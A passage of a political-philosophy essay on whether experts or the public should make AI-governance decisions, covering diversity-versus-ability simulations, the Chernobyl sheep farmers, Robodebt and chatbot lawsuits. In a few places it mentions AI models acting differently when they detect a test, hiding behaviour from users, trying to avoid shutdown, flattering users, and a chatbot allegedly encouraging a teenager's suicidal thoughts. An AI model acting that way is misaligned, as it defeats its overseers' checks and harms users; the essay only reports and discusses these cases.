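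The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in 2019. According to Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Singer criticises Hong and Page's measure of diversity and proposes measuring how much of the range of search methods the members cover between them. Hong and Page compare two lists place by place, so the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 count as completely different, although agents with those lists get stuck in the same positions. B and C also count as completely different. Ten agents can reach the highest possible diversity on this measure while using only ten of the twenty step sizes, whereas ten random agents use about sixteen on average. Thompson's test therefore does not rule out that covering more search methods matters.

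The groups Thompson lists from one run of her simulation fit Singer's view. Together, the ten best agents use only ten of the twenty step sizes, while the ten random agents use nineteen. Three of the best agents have the same three steps in different orders. Drawing agents at random is a good way to get a wide range of steps, but a deliberately chosen group with the same range would do as well. Duijf thinks Singer and Daniel Kuehn have answered Thompson's objection about randomness.

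### From diversity to numbers

Hong and Page compare groups of equal size, so their results do not directly favour larger groups. Landemore argues that nobody knows which problems a society will face, so nobody can tell in advance whose way of thinking it will need. She concludes that including everyone is the easiest and cheapest way to secure cognitive diversity. She calls this the "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem", but she never formalised it.

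The argument has some force. Someone who knew only the individual scores of A, B and C would leave A out, although only A can move the group on from position 6. Romaniega, otherwise a severe critic, accepts that when we are uncertain which agents a group needs, the only sure way to get them is to include everyone.

But Hong and Page's figures do little to support very large groups. Doubling the random group from ten agents to twenty raised its score by only 0.19 points, while doubling the group of the best agents raised its score by 1.22. Ten random agents cover about 11.3 of the 12 step sizes on average, so more agents have little to add. This supports having ten or twenty varied people, far fewer than an electorate. Hong and Page say that an ideal group would be both able and diverse, and a government could try to appoint such a group without consulting the public. *Democracy Isn't That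 Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) argues that their results suggest at least some non-democratic alternatives would make better decisions than democracy.

Extra members can also do harm. Arguing against Brennan's epistocracy, Landemore asks what excluding anyone would achieve. In her view, deliberation filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed voice can only delay the conclusion. But an extra member can make the result worse even on the ring. Starting from position 0, C alone reaches a value of 40. If B joins and goes first, each of its moves improves the solution, but they take the group to position 6, where both agents get stuck at a value of 25.

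Real participants can do worse than B because they can talk a group out of a good idea. The theorem's first condition rules this out. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and a group stops when one member reverses another's change. The diverse group then sometimes fails to find the best solution, while a less diverse group without such a member always finds it. He does not claim that this describes politics. His stopping rule favors his conclusion, just as the use of copies favored Hong and Page's, and his able group still needs someone who can improve each imperfect solution. But he shows how much their result depends on nobody making a solution worse. He thinks Landemore's reasoning, once corrected, supports including only people above some threshold of ability. Landemore herself assumes that citizens on average meet a minimal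 threshold, so much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

The political scientist Paul Quirk rejects applying these models to politics at all. He thinks the computer experiments are heavily biased towards their result and nearly irrelevant to real political decisions. He also objects that Landemore compares idealised forms of rule, and so ignores how well each can overcome fixed habits of thought and combine different kinds of information. Hong and Page acknowledge that their model leaves out learning and communication. An agent on the ring can never learn a new step, but a committee of experts can call witnesses, commission a study or hire someone with a skill it lacks. Citizens can learn too, but a permanent committee will usually have more time and staff for it.

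Studies of group problem solving also suggest caution. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, used simulations and experiments to compare two methods. In one, people took turns building on the previous person's solution. In the other, they worked separately and the group adopted the best solution. Which method did better depended on the members' skill and the complexity of the problem. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

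### Yes-or-no decisions

Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, shows that the theorem's conditions cannot all hold when there are only two options. The diversity condition requires some agent to move from the worse option to the better one. Since no agent makes a solution worse, that agent also stays at the better option if it starts there. It therefore always finds the best solution, which the difficulty condition forbids. The theorem cannot support public deliberation about whether to release an AI model if the only choices are yes and no.

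The conditions can hold with three options, such as releasing the model, withholding it and releasing it only to selected testers. But such a short list leaves little to search. When Duijf simulated a version of Hong and Page's model with ten options, diverse teams and expert teams did equally well.

Duijf therefore built a different model for yes-or-no judgements. Each member of a team consults a few sources of evidence and gives the answer that most of them support. Some sources point to the right answer more often than others. The experts are the people who consult the most reliable sources, so they tend to consult the same ones.

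In one of his examples, each of three team members consults three of 18 sources. Suppose four sources are right 90% of the time and the rest are no better than a coin toss. Three experts who share the four good sources and pool their evidence are right about 97% of the time, while a diverse team may have only worthless sources. If instead the best four are right 60% of the time and the rest 59%, the experts are right about 65% of the time. A diverse team with nine separate sources is right about 71% of the time, because the extra evidence makes up for its slightly lower quality.

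Duijf then simulated teams of nine, whose members each consulted five out of 13 or 17 sources. Diverse teams did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and expert teams did better at 55% or 60%. At 65% the experts were usually slightly ahead. Results were similar whether the members voted on their opinions or pooled their evidence. The experts were limited by their shared sources, and when they voted on their opinions, the team was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. But when sources were poor, even the best expert alone did better than a diverse team.

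He concludes that a small citizens' assembly should put expertise before diversity, at least if accuracy is all that matters. He bases this on research that, in his reading, suggests voters make the right choice less than 80% of the time and probably less than 70%. In his model, members this accurate have sources that are right about 55% or 60% of the time.

This is a serious problem for anyone who applies "diversity trumps ability" to yes-or-no questions. But voters in an election may have looked at very little evidence, while assembly members hear witnesses, who may be better sources than the ones they would otherwise rely on. Duijf's expert teams also consist of the most accurate people. A government that mistook seniority or confidence for accuracy could end up with a panel whose members share sources, as Duijf's experts do, but are less reliable.

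### Which AI decisions resemble a search

Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that diversity does not really trump ability and that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases. But the mechanism he calls "baton-passing", which happens on the ring when A continues from where B got stuck, may still be useful. He argues that it occurs in more situations than the theorem covers, including bargaining between people who do not share values, and that it can help explain gradual improvement over time.

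Hong and Page's agents all agree on the value of every position, but people who negotiate a rule for AI do not. A company may want a cheap rule for reporting accidents, while a hospital that uses the company's model wants early warning of faults. The hospital might still suggest an amendment that costs the company nothing, and an engineer at the company might find a cheaper way to give the hospital what it wants. Once they run out of such improvements, any change that helps one side will hurt the other, and someone has to decide whose interests matter more.

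Designing the accident rule is otherwise a good example of a search. There are many possible versions, and people can improve a draft they could not have written. A lawyer might notice a loophole, an engineer might know that the company does not record the information the rule requires, and a nurse might see that hospital staff would not recognise the faults they must report. The companies that signed the White House accord face similar design problems when they set their internal safety standards. By contrast, whether to release a particular model that meets the standards may be a yes-or-no question, to which jury theorems and Duijf's model are more relevant.

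However, an agent on the ring can immediately tell whether a new position is better. Landemore similarly says that the best solution must be obvious to all participants once they think of it. It may take years to find out whether a rule for AI works, and until then a bad amendment with a persuasive advocate can look like an improvement. Searching for faults in an AI model often meets this requirement better. If someone gets a chatbot to reveal a customer's private data, anyone can see that the attempt succeeded, and failed attempts do little harm. A varied group of testers could therefore be very useful even if most of them found nothing.

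Other searches demand skills that most people lack. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that ability tends to matter more than diversity in hard technical or mathematical problems. Someone who cannot read code can rarely improve the code of a safety control. A group can also be diverse without including the public. In Hong and Page's example of an employer choosing between the best applicants and a random selection, every applicant has scored at least 60% on an ability test. For many AI rules, a panel of engineers, lawyers, auditors and security researchers might be diverse enough. To justify including the public, epistemic democrats would have to show that ordinary citizens can suggest improvements that such a panel would miss.

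## When experts do better in the models

The best agents in Hong and Page's simulation are not real experts, because their success on one random ring does not carry over to the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) illustrate real expertise with judging the fuel efficiency of cars. Someone who is an expert on the 2016 models should also do well with the 2017 models. Predictability is the extent to which success carries over.

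Grim and colleagues listed the nine best agents on each of several random rings. On one ring, all nine used steps 4 and 12, but on the next two rings none of the nine best used either. Across 100 rings, each of the twelve possible steps appeared in 20% to 30% of the best agents' lists. They suggest calling these agents the luckiest instead of the best.

*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018), by largely the same researchers, tested whether skill carried over by dividing the ring in half and comparing each agent's scores on the two halves. Scores on one half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other. The paper compares this with Robert Hodgson's study of a Californian wine competition, in which he served judges the same wine more than once. About 10% of the judges were consistent in any given year, but those judges were no more consistent than the others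 the following year, so a panel of the most consistent judges would have been selected by luck.

Hong and Page's result holds on random rings. When Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the random group beat the group of the best performers 97.6% of the time. But Holman and colleagues think the result shows only that a diverse group typically does best on problems that have no real experts.

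### Rings with slopes and stairs

To create real experts, both papers made the ring smoother. They gave random values to only some positions and filled in the rest along straight lines between them. With a smoothing factor of 4, the random values are about four positions apart on average. Neighbouring positions then have similar values, so the ring has slopes that an agent can climb.

Some steps now work well on almost every ring. A step of 1 climbs a slope without overshooting. If four neighbouring positions are worth 10, 20, 40 and 30, an agent at 20 that tries a step of 2 lands on 30 and misses the peak at 40. A step of 12, the longest allowed, helps an agent cross valleys. At a smoothing factor of 5, nearly all the best agents had both 1 and 12 on their lists.

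These are the results for groups of nine agents who take turns:

| Smoothing factor | Variation in scores on one half of the ring explained by scores on the other | Group that does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Random |
| 1 | 61% | Random |
| 2 | 86% | Random |
| 3 | 90% | Random |
| 4 | 92% | Roughly equal |
| 5 to 20 | 85% to 92% | Best agents |

Experts do not always beat random groups, even when their skill carries over. At smoothing factors of 2 and 3 in the table, the best agents are experts by Holman and colleagues' test, but random groups still beat them. Predictable performance is a reason to choose people by their record, but the people with the best records may not form the best panel, because they may all rely on the same few methods.

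The number of available methods also affects which group wins. Grim and colleagues found that the best agents win when the longest available step is less than roughly three times the smoothing factor. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents win if steps go up to 12, but random groups win if steps go up to 24. The best agents also have an advantage when groups are small, since three random agents cover far fewer steps than nine.

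Where the experts do better, their lead is small. At a smoothing factor of 6, they scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. The random groups' lead on purely random rings was more than five times as large. Neither lead is large enough to guide a government's appointments, and Grim and colleagues warn against basing policy on the model without evidence that it fits the problem at hand.

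Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving*, added a different kind of structure, a staircase of rising values on an otherwise random ring. An agent can climb the staircase only with certain step sizes, such as 5 and 12, and the more sizes a staircase requires, the harder it is to climb. Able groups did better than random groups when the groups were small and the staircase required few step sizes, while random groups had a slight advantage when the groups were large and the staircase required many.

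The two philosophers explain why in a follow-up, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. On staircases that required three steps, the able groups' lead disappeared once groups had more than ten members. A large random group is likely to have every possible step among its members, so it can try them all. This is an advantage on a ring with twelve steps, but a committee designing a rule for AI cannot try every method anyone might think of.

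### Taking turns or searching at the same time

In all these results the agents take turns, but they can also search simultaneously. Every agent then starts from the same position, the group moves to the best position any of them finds, and they search again from there. Hong and Page reported that searching simultaneously made no apparent difference, but Grim and colleagues found that it removes much of the best agents' advantage on smoother rings.

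Agents B and C from the earlier example show one reason. When they started from position 0 and B went first, they got stuck at 25. If they search simultaneously, the group compares B's 25 with the 40 that C reaches alone and takes the 40. A group that searches this way never does worse than its best member would alone from the same starting point. A weak member therefore does less harm, and a second expert who finds the same position as the first adds nothing.

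The best groups usually include both top scorers and random agents. The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* compares groups of nine with different mixes of the two. When agents took turns on the smoother rings, the best groups had seven or eight top scorers. When they searched simultaneously, the best groups had three or four, and groups of only top scorers did worst at almost every level of smoothness. On the most random rings, according to Holman and colleagues, the best groups covered as many different steps as possible.

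These proportions show which mix did best at each level of smoothness but not by how much, because the charts behind them set the best group's score to 1 and the worst group's to 0. The simulation also identifies the top scorers perfectly, which nobody choosing a real committee can do.

A real committee takes turns when it amends a single draft line by line, and comes closer to searching simultaneously when it asks its members for separate proposals and then picks the best. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, compare turn-taking to editing a Wikipedia article and think simultaneous search is more like real deliberation. This seems doubtful, because people in a meeting speak one at a time and the early speakers influence the later ones. A committee that wants the benefits of simultaneous search probably has to collect proposals before the discussion starts.

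Splitting up a large group can also help. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents who exchange reasons for and against a claim. Each reason has a weight, and the correct answer is the side with the greater total weight. In one version, everyone deliberates together. In the other, small groups deliberate separately for half the time, and then representatives who have collected their groups' strongest reasons deliberate among themselves for the remaining time. The representatives often did at least as well as the full assembly, including when time was short.

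The agents in the small group were no more capable than anyone else. They did well because they began with the strongest reasons and because the second stage gave entrenched opinions a chance to change. This partly answers the complaint that the public is too slow, because it suggests a few people can save time without being experts. However, the agents in this model all agree on how much weight each reason deserves, and people arguing about AI often disagree about that.

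### Landemore and Sakai's review

Landemore's earlier case for democracy depended partly on the assumption that political problems are unpredictable. She has since moved some way towards her critics. She and Sakai, a political theorist, reviewed the research that followed Hong and Page's paper. They narrowed 2,662 works that cited the paper or Page's later book down to ten core studies that replicated or analysed the model. Their review is a draft for a November 2024 conference. As of January 2026, the public record of Sakai's research project, *Epistemic Democracy and Systematic Review of Mathematical Models of Democracy*, still listed it only as a conference presentation.

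This is the pattern they report:

| Predictability of the problem | Taking turns | Searching simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Diverse groups ahead | Diverse groups ahead |
| Moderate | No difference, or able groups slightly ahead | Diverse groups slightly ahead, or mixed results |
| High | Able groups ahead | No difference, or able groups ahead |

They use Plato's allegory of the cave to describe who should decide. Deep in the cave, where nobody can see, ordinary citizens should decide by default. Towards the exit, as questions become more predictable, experts should have more of a say. They cite parliamentary committees in Brussels, made up of 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament, as a real example of a mixed group. But politicians count as experts here only if their past success shows that they will do well on the next question.

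The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Only five of the ten report results for problems of moderate or high predictability. Two of these, by Grim and colleagues and by Holman and colleagues, share most of their authors and some of their data. A third builds on a simulation by Daniel Singer, an author of both. The other two are Reijula and Kuorikoski's paper and their follow-up, which restates the staircase results. The pattern therefore depends on two ways of adding structure to the same ring. If the ring is a poor model of deliberation, all five studies are misleading in the same way.

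Diverse groups do not always do better when predictability is low, either. Before they devised the ring, Hong and Page used a model in which a solution is a row of yes-or-no choices and each agent knows a few combinations of choices to reverse. In their follow-up paper, Reijula and Kuorikoski simulated this model with random values and found no systematic difference between able groups and random ones when the starting point and the order of the agents' moves varied. Landemore and Sakai acknowledge this exception, but they later write that all the simulation studies favour diversity when predictability is low.

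### Measuring predictability with newspapers

Landemore and Sakai also try to rank policy areas by predictability. They use an index by the economists Baker, Bloom and Davis, which tracks how often newspapers mention uncertainty in connection with each area, and they "crudely assume" that uncertainty in the news means low predictability. On average from January 1985 to June 2023, health care scores highest, at 132, and national security and monetary policy score lowest, at 96 each. Taxes and regulation are in between, at around 110. Landemore and Sakai suggest leaving health care to democratic decision-making, national security and monetary policy to experts, and the areas in between to a mix of citizens and experts.

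The assumption is too crude to be very useful. Journalists write about uncertainty when they know that something is uncertain, and governments keep much of national security secret. National security comes out as one of the most predictable areas, even though the period includes the attacks of September 2001, which surprised most people. An article about uncertain policy may also be about what the government will do next rather than how hard it is to find a good policy.

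More basically, the scores may not show whether one area is more uncertain than another. All eleven areas score between 95 and 133, and sovereign debt scores slightly higher than taxes, although American newspapers surely mention taxes far more often. This suggests that the index sets each area's average over some base period to 100. If so, the ranking shows only where mentions of uncertainty have increased most since then.

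Even a better index would rank whole policy areas, and questions within one area can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure is much easier to predict than how a new insurance system will change people's behaviour, though both questions belong to health care. Officials can also easily relabel a decision. Since an intelligence chief leads the American task force on AI, its decisions might go to experts as matters of national security under Landemore and Sakai's ranking. The same decisions would go to a mixed group if officials described them as regulation.

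### Four questions about AI

For each question, it is more useful to ask whether people who have answered similar questions well are likely to do so again. Four questions about AI show how the answer varies.

The most predictable question is whether a model resists a known exploit, meaning a method that has already made other models do something their developers tried to prevent. A tester repeats the method and sees whether it works. Someone who can do this competently with one model can probably do it with another, so a small team of specialists should be enough. Looking for new exploits is less predictable, which is another reason to have a varied group of testers do it.

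An evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests whether an AI model could, for example, seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Skill carries over to some extent from one evaluation to the next, because biologists know which steps are hard and evaluators can reuse their tests. But a new AI model may help in a way that nobody has tested, or behave differently if it detects the test. In the deliberation models, tasks like this seem to favor a group made up mostly of experts, with one or two members who use different methods. Those members could be specialists from other fields.

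AI's effect on employment is harder to predict. Economists can study earlier technologies, but these are a good guide only if AI affects work in similar ways. Much also depends on what employers, workers and governments decide to do. Knowing how to build AI systems is not evidence that someone can predict this effect. Landemore and Sakai give a similar warning about asset managers, whose mathematical skill impresses clients even though there is no evidence that it helps them beat a basic index fund over the long term. A roughly equal mix of specialists and non-specialists seems reasonable here, especially if they make their proposals separately before discussing them.

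The least predictable question is whether people will eventually lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems. There are no past cases on which anyone could have shown good judgement, which by Landemore and Sakai's reasoning would make it a question for citizens. But an agent on the ring can check a new position quickly, and nobody can do the same with a plan for keeping control of AI over several decades. The models therefore give little reason to trust a diverse group with this question either, though they do give some reason not to rely on a single school of thought. Parts of the question are more predictable. For instance, specialists can repeatedly test whether present AI systems try to avoid being shut down, though it is unclear how much this reveals about later systems.

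### Who decides how predictable a question is

Someone has to judge how predictable a question is before predictability can be used to decide who should answer it. AI engineers may overestimate how predictable a question is when it resembles the ones they are good at. They also have an interest in calling a question predictable, since that is a reason to let them decide it. Members of the public may underestimate predictability if they do not know how reliable a technical test is. If the engineers alone judged predictability, they could choose which decisions to keep for themselves.

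Past performance can settle some of these disagreements. Evaluators could judge the same model twice without knowing it, as Hodgson's wine judges did with wines, or someone could check whether the evaluators with the best record one year also have the best record the next. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because an evaluator can be consistently wrong. These checks also require many similar questions with known answers, which exploit tests provide but long-run loss of control does not. A good record could also stop predicting good judgment if a new kind of AI system made the old methods useless.

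When nobody can tell how predictable a question is, a mixed group may be the safest choice. In the supplement's simulations of simultaneous search, groups with at least one top scorer and at least one random agent beat groups made up entirely of either type at every level of smoothness. Someone appointing a mixed group would not need to know whether the problem had real experts. But the members might still need expertise to recognise the best proposal.

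## What people affected by AI know that specialists may miss

A panel of engineers, lawyers and auditors may be good at searching for solutions and still not know how an AI system is affecting people. The argument from dispersed knowledge is based on the premise that some relevant facts are available first, and sometimes only, to people in particular circumstances. It doesn't require the public to reason better than specialists, or the public's errors to cancel out.

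Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but said that an economy also depends on local knowledge, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Hayek thought planners could not get this from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. He concluded that planners should leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices most of what he needed to know about the rest of the economy.

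The value of local knowledge doesn't by itself justify democracy, since a parliament is as centralized as a ministry, and Hayek wanted markets to put that knowledge to use. Markets can do this for some harms from AI, because customers who dislike a chatbot can stop paying for it. But people whose employer or government uses an AI system on them usually can't switch to another one.

John Dewey had already given a political version of the argument in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). His remark about the shoe that pinches is part of a larger claim that experts who rule become a separate class and lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, so ruling without the public makes their knowledge worse. Dewey valued elections mainly because the discussion before them reveals people's needs. He left factual research to experts and asked the public only to judge how the findings bear on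 common concerns.

In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that Dewey's account explains the value of democracy better than the jury theorem or Hong and Page's theorem. Dewey treats a policy as an experiment. The government tries it, people learn what it is like to live under it, and those it harms can object, protest and vote. A democracy can therefore make good decisions in the long run even if its first attempts are often wrong. Anderson's example is community forestry in South Asia, where the groups that manage forests have suppressed women's participation and so lost much of what women know from gathering firewood and fodder. If she is right, we should compare experts and the public partly by how quickly each would discover and correct a mistake.

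### Sheep farmers and scientists after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Britain. The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, an affected area in north-west England. The case has become the standard example of experts ignoring local knowledge.

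Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. Then, on 20 June, the agriculture minister banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales. He assured the public that food in the shops was safe (Hansard, 1986). Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but in July the government extended it indefinitely. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the restrictions initially covered more than four million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock.

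The scientists expected three weeks because a lamb gets rid of about half the caesium in its body every 12 days. The ministry had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. At that rate, the level would fall below the limit in about a week and to roughly 450 in three weeks, as long as the lamb ate no more caesium. The scientists thought it wouldn't, because they relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. But caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soils of the uplands, so it kept passing into the grass and then into the lambs.

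The farmers knew how hill farming works. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the contamination fell, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Lambs that stay on the farm also eat grass that other sheep need, so selling late can damage the next year's lamb crop. Some farmers who followed the advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

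The scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the sheep. They spread different amounts on several plots and fenced sheep in on each to compare the results. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

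Wynne thinks the scientists failed to recognise the farmers as experts because farmers learn their trade by apprenticeship and don't write it down. The scientists also expressed great confidence and did not admit their mistakes, so the farmers stopped believing them about other things. Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, since it was about two to one in Chernobyl's fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers' doubts were partly justified, although some of their evidence was weak, such as the observation that steam from the cooling towers hit the hills where contamination was highest.

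The biologist Lewis Wolpert, in *Woolly thinking in the field*, reviewed a book that includes Wynne's study and complained that its contributors showed little understanding of science. His complaint does not explain away the bentonite experiment. Nisbet, who works in radiation protection, agrees with Wynne that officials ignored the farmers' expertise, although she bases this partly on his work.

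But the study doesn't show that the general public should have been in charge. The farmers were specialists without formal qualifications, and a random sample of British citizens would not have known how fenced sheep behave. The farmers were needed to correct the advice about farming, but a wider range of scientists could have corrected the worst scientific error, the forecast of how long the contamination would last. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known it would last and had warned the government, but that physical scientists dominated the official advisory system. By February 1988, the government itself was dismissing a claim about caesium because it came from a study of American silt rather than upland peat (Hansard, 1988).

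Relations improved once scientists spent time on the farms, where farmers helped them measure the radioactivity of the sheep and discussed the results with them. In 1997, independent scientists asked farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to the restrictions, such as giving the sheep clean feed or a drug that reduces how much caesium they absorb. The scientists learned that many of these options would damage the landscape, cost too much or spoil the lamb's natural image. A technical reassessment ended the restrictions in 2012, when The Independent counted 342 farms still under them. The reassessment found that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most about a fifth of the usual reference dose.

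### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. It used a much simpler calculation than any modern AI system. The scheme compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with their tax records. According to Services Australia, the agency responsible for benefits, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019.

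Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records often covered a whole year, so the scheme spread the annual income evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives them $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so the government appears to have overpaid them. Hayek's objection to statistics applies here because the annual total, though correct, leaves out when they earned the money, which is what their entitlement depended on.

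Recipients could see that their own debts were wrong, but some officials had seen problems with the scheme before it began. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Human Services set out the plan in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In November, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), one official expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing, and other public servants later said they had felt silenced.

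The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Yet the government persisted with it for almost three more years, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the government often ignored the advocates and activists who had pointed out the scheme's unfairness.

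The recipients' knowledge had so little effect partly because the officials' reasoning discounted it in advance. Later legal advice within the government seems to have rested on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report some income. The commission called this an "extraordinary assumption", in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Anyone who makes that assumption will hear a recipient's protest as an excuse, so the scheme could produce hundreds of thousands of complaints without anyone taking them as evidence that the calculation was wrong.

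In 2019 a recipient named Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court instead of using the agency's complicated complaints process. The New Daily (2023) reports that she later told the commission she still did not know how her debt had arisen. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and late that year the court found the scheme unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

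### Chatbots and young users

Families have also alerted AI companies to harms. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They had found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and alleged that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, but on the day of the lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

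Changes followed within months. In September 2025, parents from both families testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In October, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

It is harder here to say who knew first. The boy in California knew what ChatGPT was telling him, but he may not have seen it as harmful. His parents did, and would have acted, but they read the conversations only after he died. OpenAI had the conversations all along, and the parents alleged that its software had flagged hundreds of his messages for mentioning self-harm. If so, the company had the data but nobody acted on it.

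The case therefore only partly supports the argument from dispersed knowledge. Families explained what the conversations meant in one person's life, which is hard to learn from a safety test made up of short exchanges. But Dewey's shoe comparison assumes that people can feel when something is harming them. A user may find a chatbot supportive even while it is harming them, and is then poorly placed to report the problem.

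### Harms that people cannot report

People can report a harm only after it has begun, and only if they can perceive it and have some idea of its cause. People affected by Robodebt could report it because the false debts arrived in letters addressed to them. A nurse who has learned to ignore a hospital system's constant false alarms, or a driver whose scheduling software leaves no time for breaks, is similarly well placed to report what is wrong.

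The use of AI to make a biological weapon does not meet these conditions. Almost everyone would be a potential victim, but that doesn't teach anyone which steps in making a weapon are difficult or whether a model makes them easier. Biologists and security specialists know far more about this. Waiting for affected people to report the harm would also be unacceptable, because it would already have happened. The public may still have views about how much of this risk is acceptable, but those views are not knowledge of how large the risk is.

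It is less clear whether ordinary users can detect behaviour that a model hides. They may stumble on behaviour that the model does not show when it detects a test. But if the model successfully deceives them, they will report that everything is fine. Discovering the deception may require researchers who can examine the model's internal workings or compare its behaviour across many situations.

Some ordinary harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. If a company's hiring software is biased against older applicants, each applicant sees only a rejection, which could have many causes. The bias shows up when someone compares thousands of applications. Applicants don't have the records to do this, so specialists with access to the company's data are more likely to discover the harm than anyone it affects.

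### Being consulted and having power

Defenders of expert rule have a strong objection in cases where people can report the harm. Officials could collect what affected people know through surveys, complaints and incident reports, then leave the decision to experts, without giving the public any power. Wynne's study is evidence that this can work, because he learned what the farmers knew by interviewing them.

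Surveys and ratings can miss much of what affected people know, but this shows only that officials should use better methods, such as long interviews and detailed complaints, not that they should share power. Wynne observes that an efficient attitude survey could easily have recorded the farmers as "don't knows". Many kept their suspicions about Sellafield private because they had relatives and neighbours who worked there. Simple ratings can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad impulses. The company said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a trial had liked the update, while some expert testers had felt that something was off.

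The better reply is that officials may ignore what they are not obliged to answer. The farmers had told the scientists who fenced in the sheep what would go wrong, so the scientists did not need a better survey. The Australian government had years of complaints about Robodebt, as well as its own lawyers' advice. It could disregard complaints but not a court. An AI company can likewise ignore a parent's email but has to respond to a lawsuit. Giving affected people power can therefore improve a decision by making those in charge pay attention to information they already have.

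People invited to take part may still lack this power. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes how France's president promised to submit the proposals of a citizens' assembly on climate "without a filter", but the government then weakened several of them. Brazil held public hearings and consultations on its bill to regulate AI, and a Senate committee incorporated 85 amendments, but Ter-Minassian finds it unclear whether public input directly influenced the text. When officials don't have to explain how they used people's contributions, it is hard to tell a consultation that improved a decision from one that officials ignored.

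The evidence gives less support to putting such decisions to the public as a whole. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, more than two years after Robodebt had become a public controversy. Most of them had never received a false debt notice, and they had many other issues to weigh. An election did help later, though well after the scheme had ended. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the party that won in 2022 had promised the inquiry during its campaign. The court was more useful to the people affected because a single recipient could demand an answer without first persuading a majority.

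For harms of this kind, giving rights to the people affected therefore seems more important than giving everyone a vote. They might, for instance, have a right to a reasoned reply to their complaints, or to appeal to an independent body that could suspend an AI system while it investigated. However, mistaken or malicious complaints could hold up a useful system. Experts could still decide initially whether and how to use the system, but they could no longer treat that decision as final when the people affected had evidence that it was wrong.

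## Value judgements inside estimates of AI risk

Before anyone can act on an estimate of how likely an AI model is to help someone make a biological weapon, someone has to decide how high a probability is too high. Knowing how AI works doesn't settle that. So although most people have no special knowledge of the probability, it doesn't follow that specialists should both estimate it and act on it, as a defender of expert rule may conclude.

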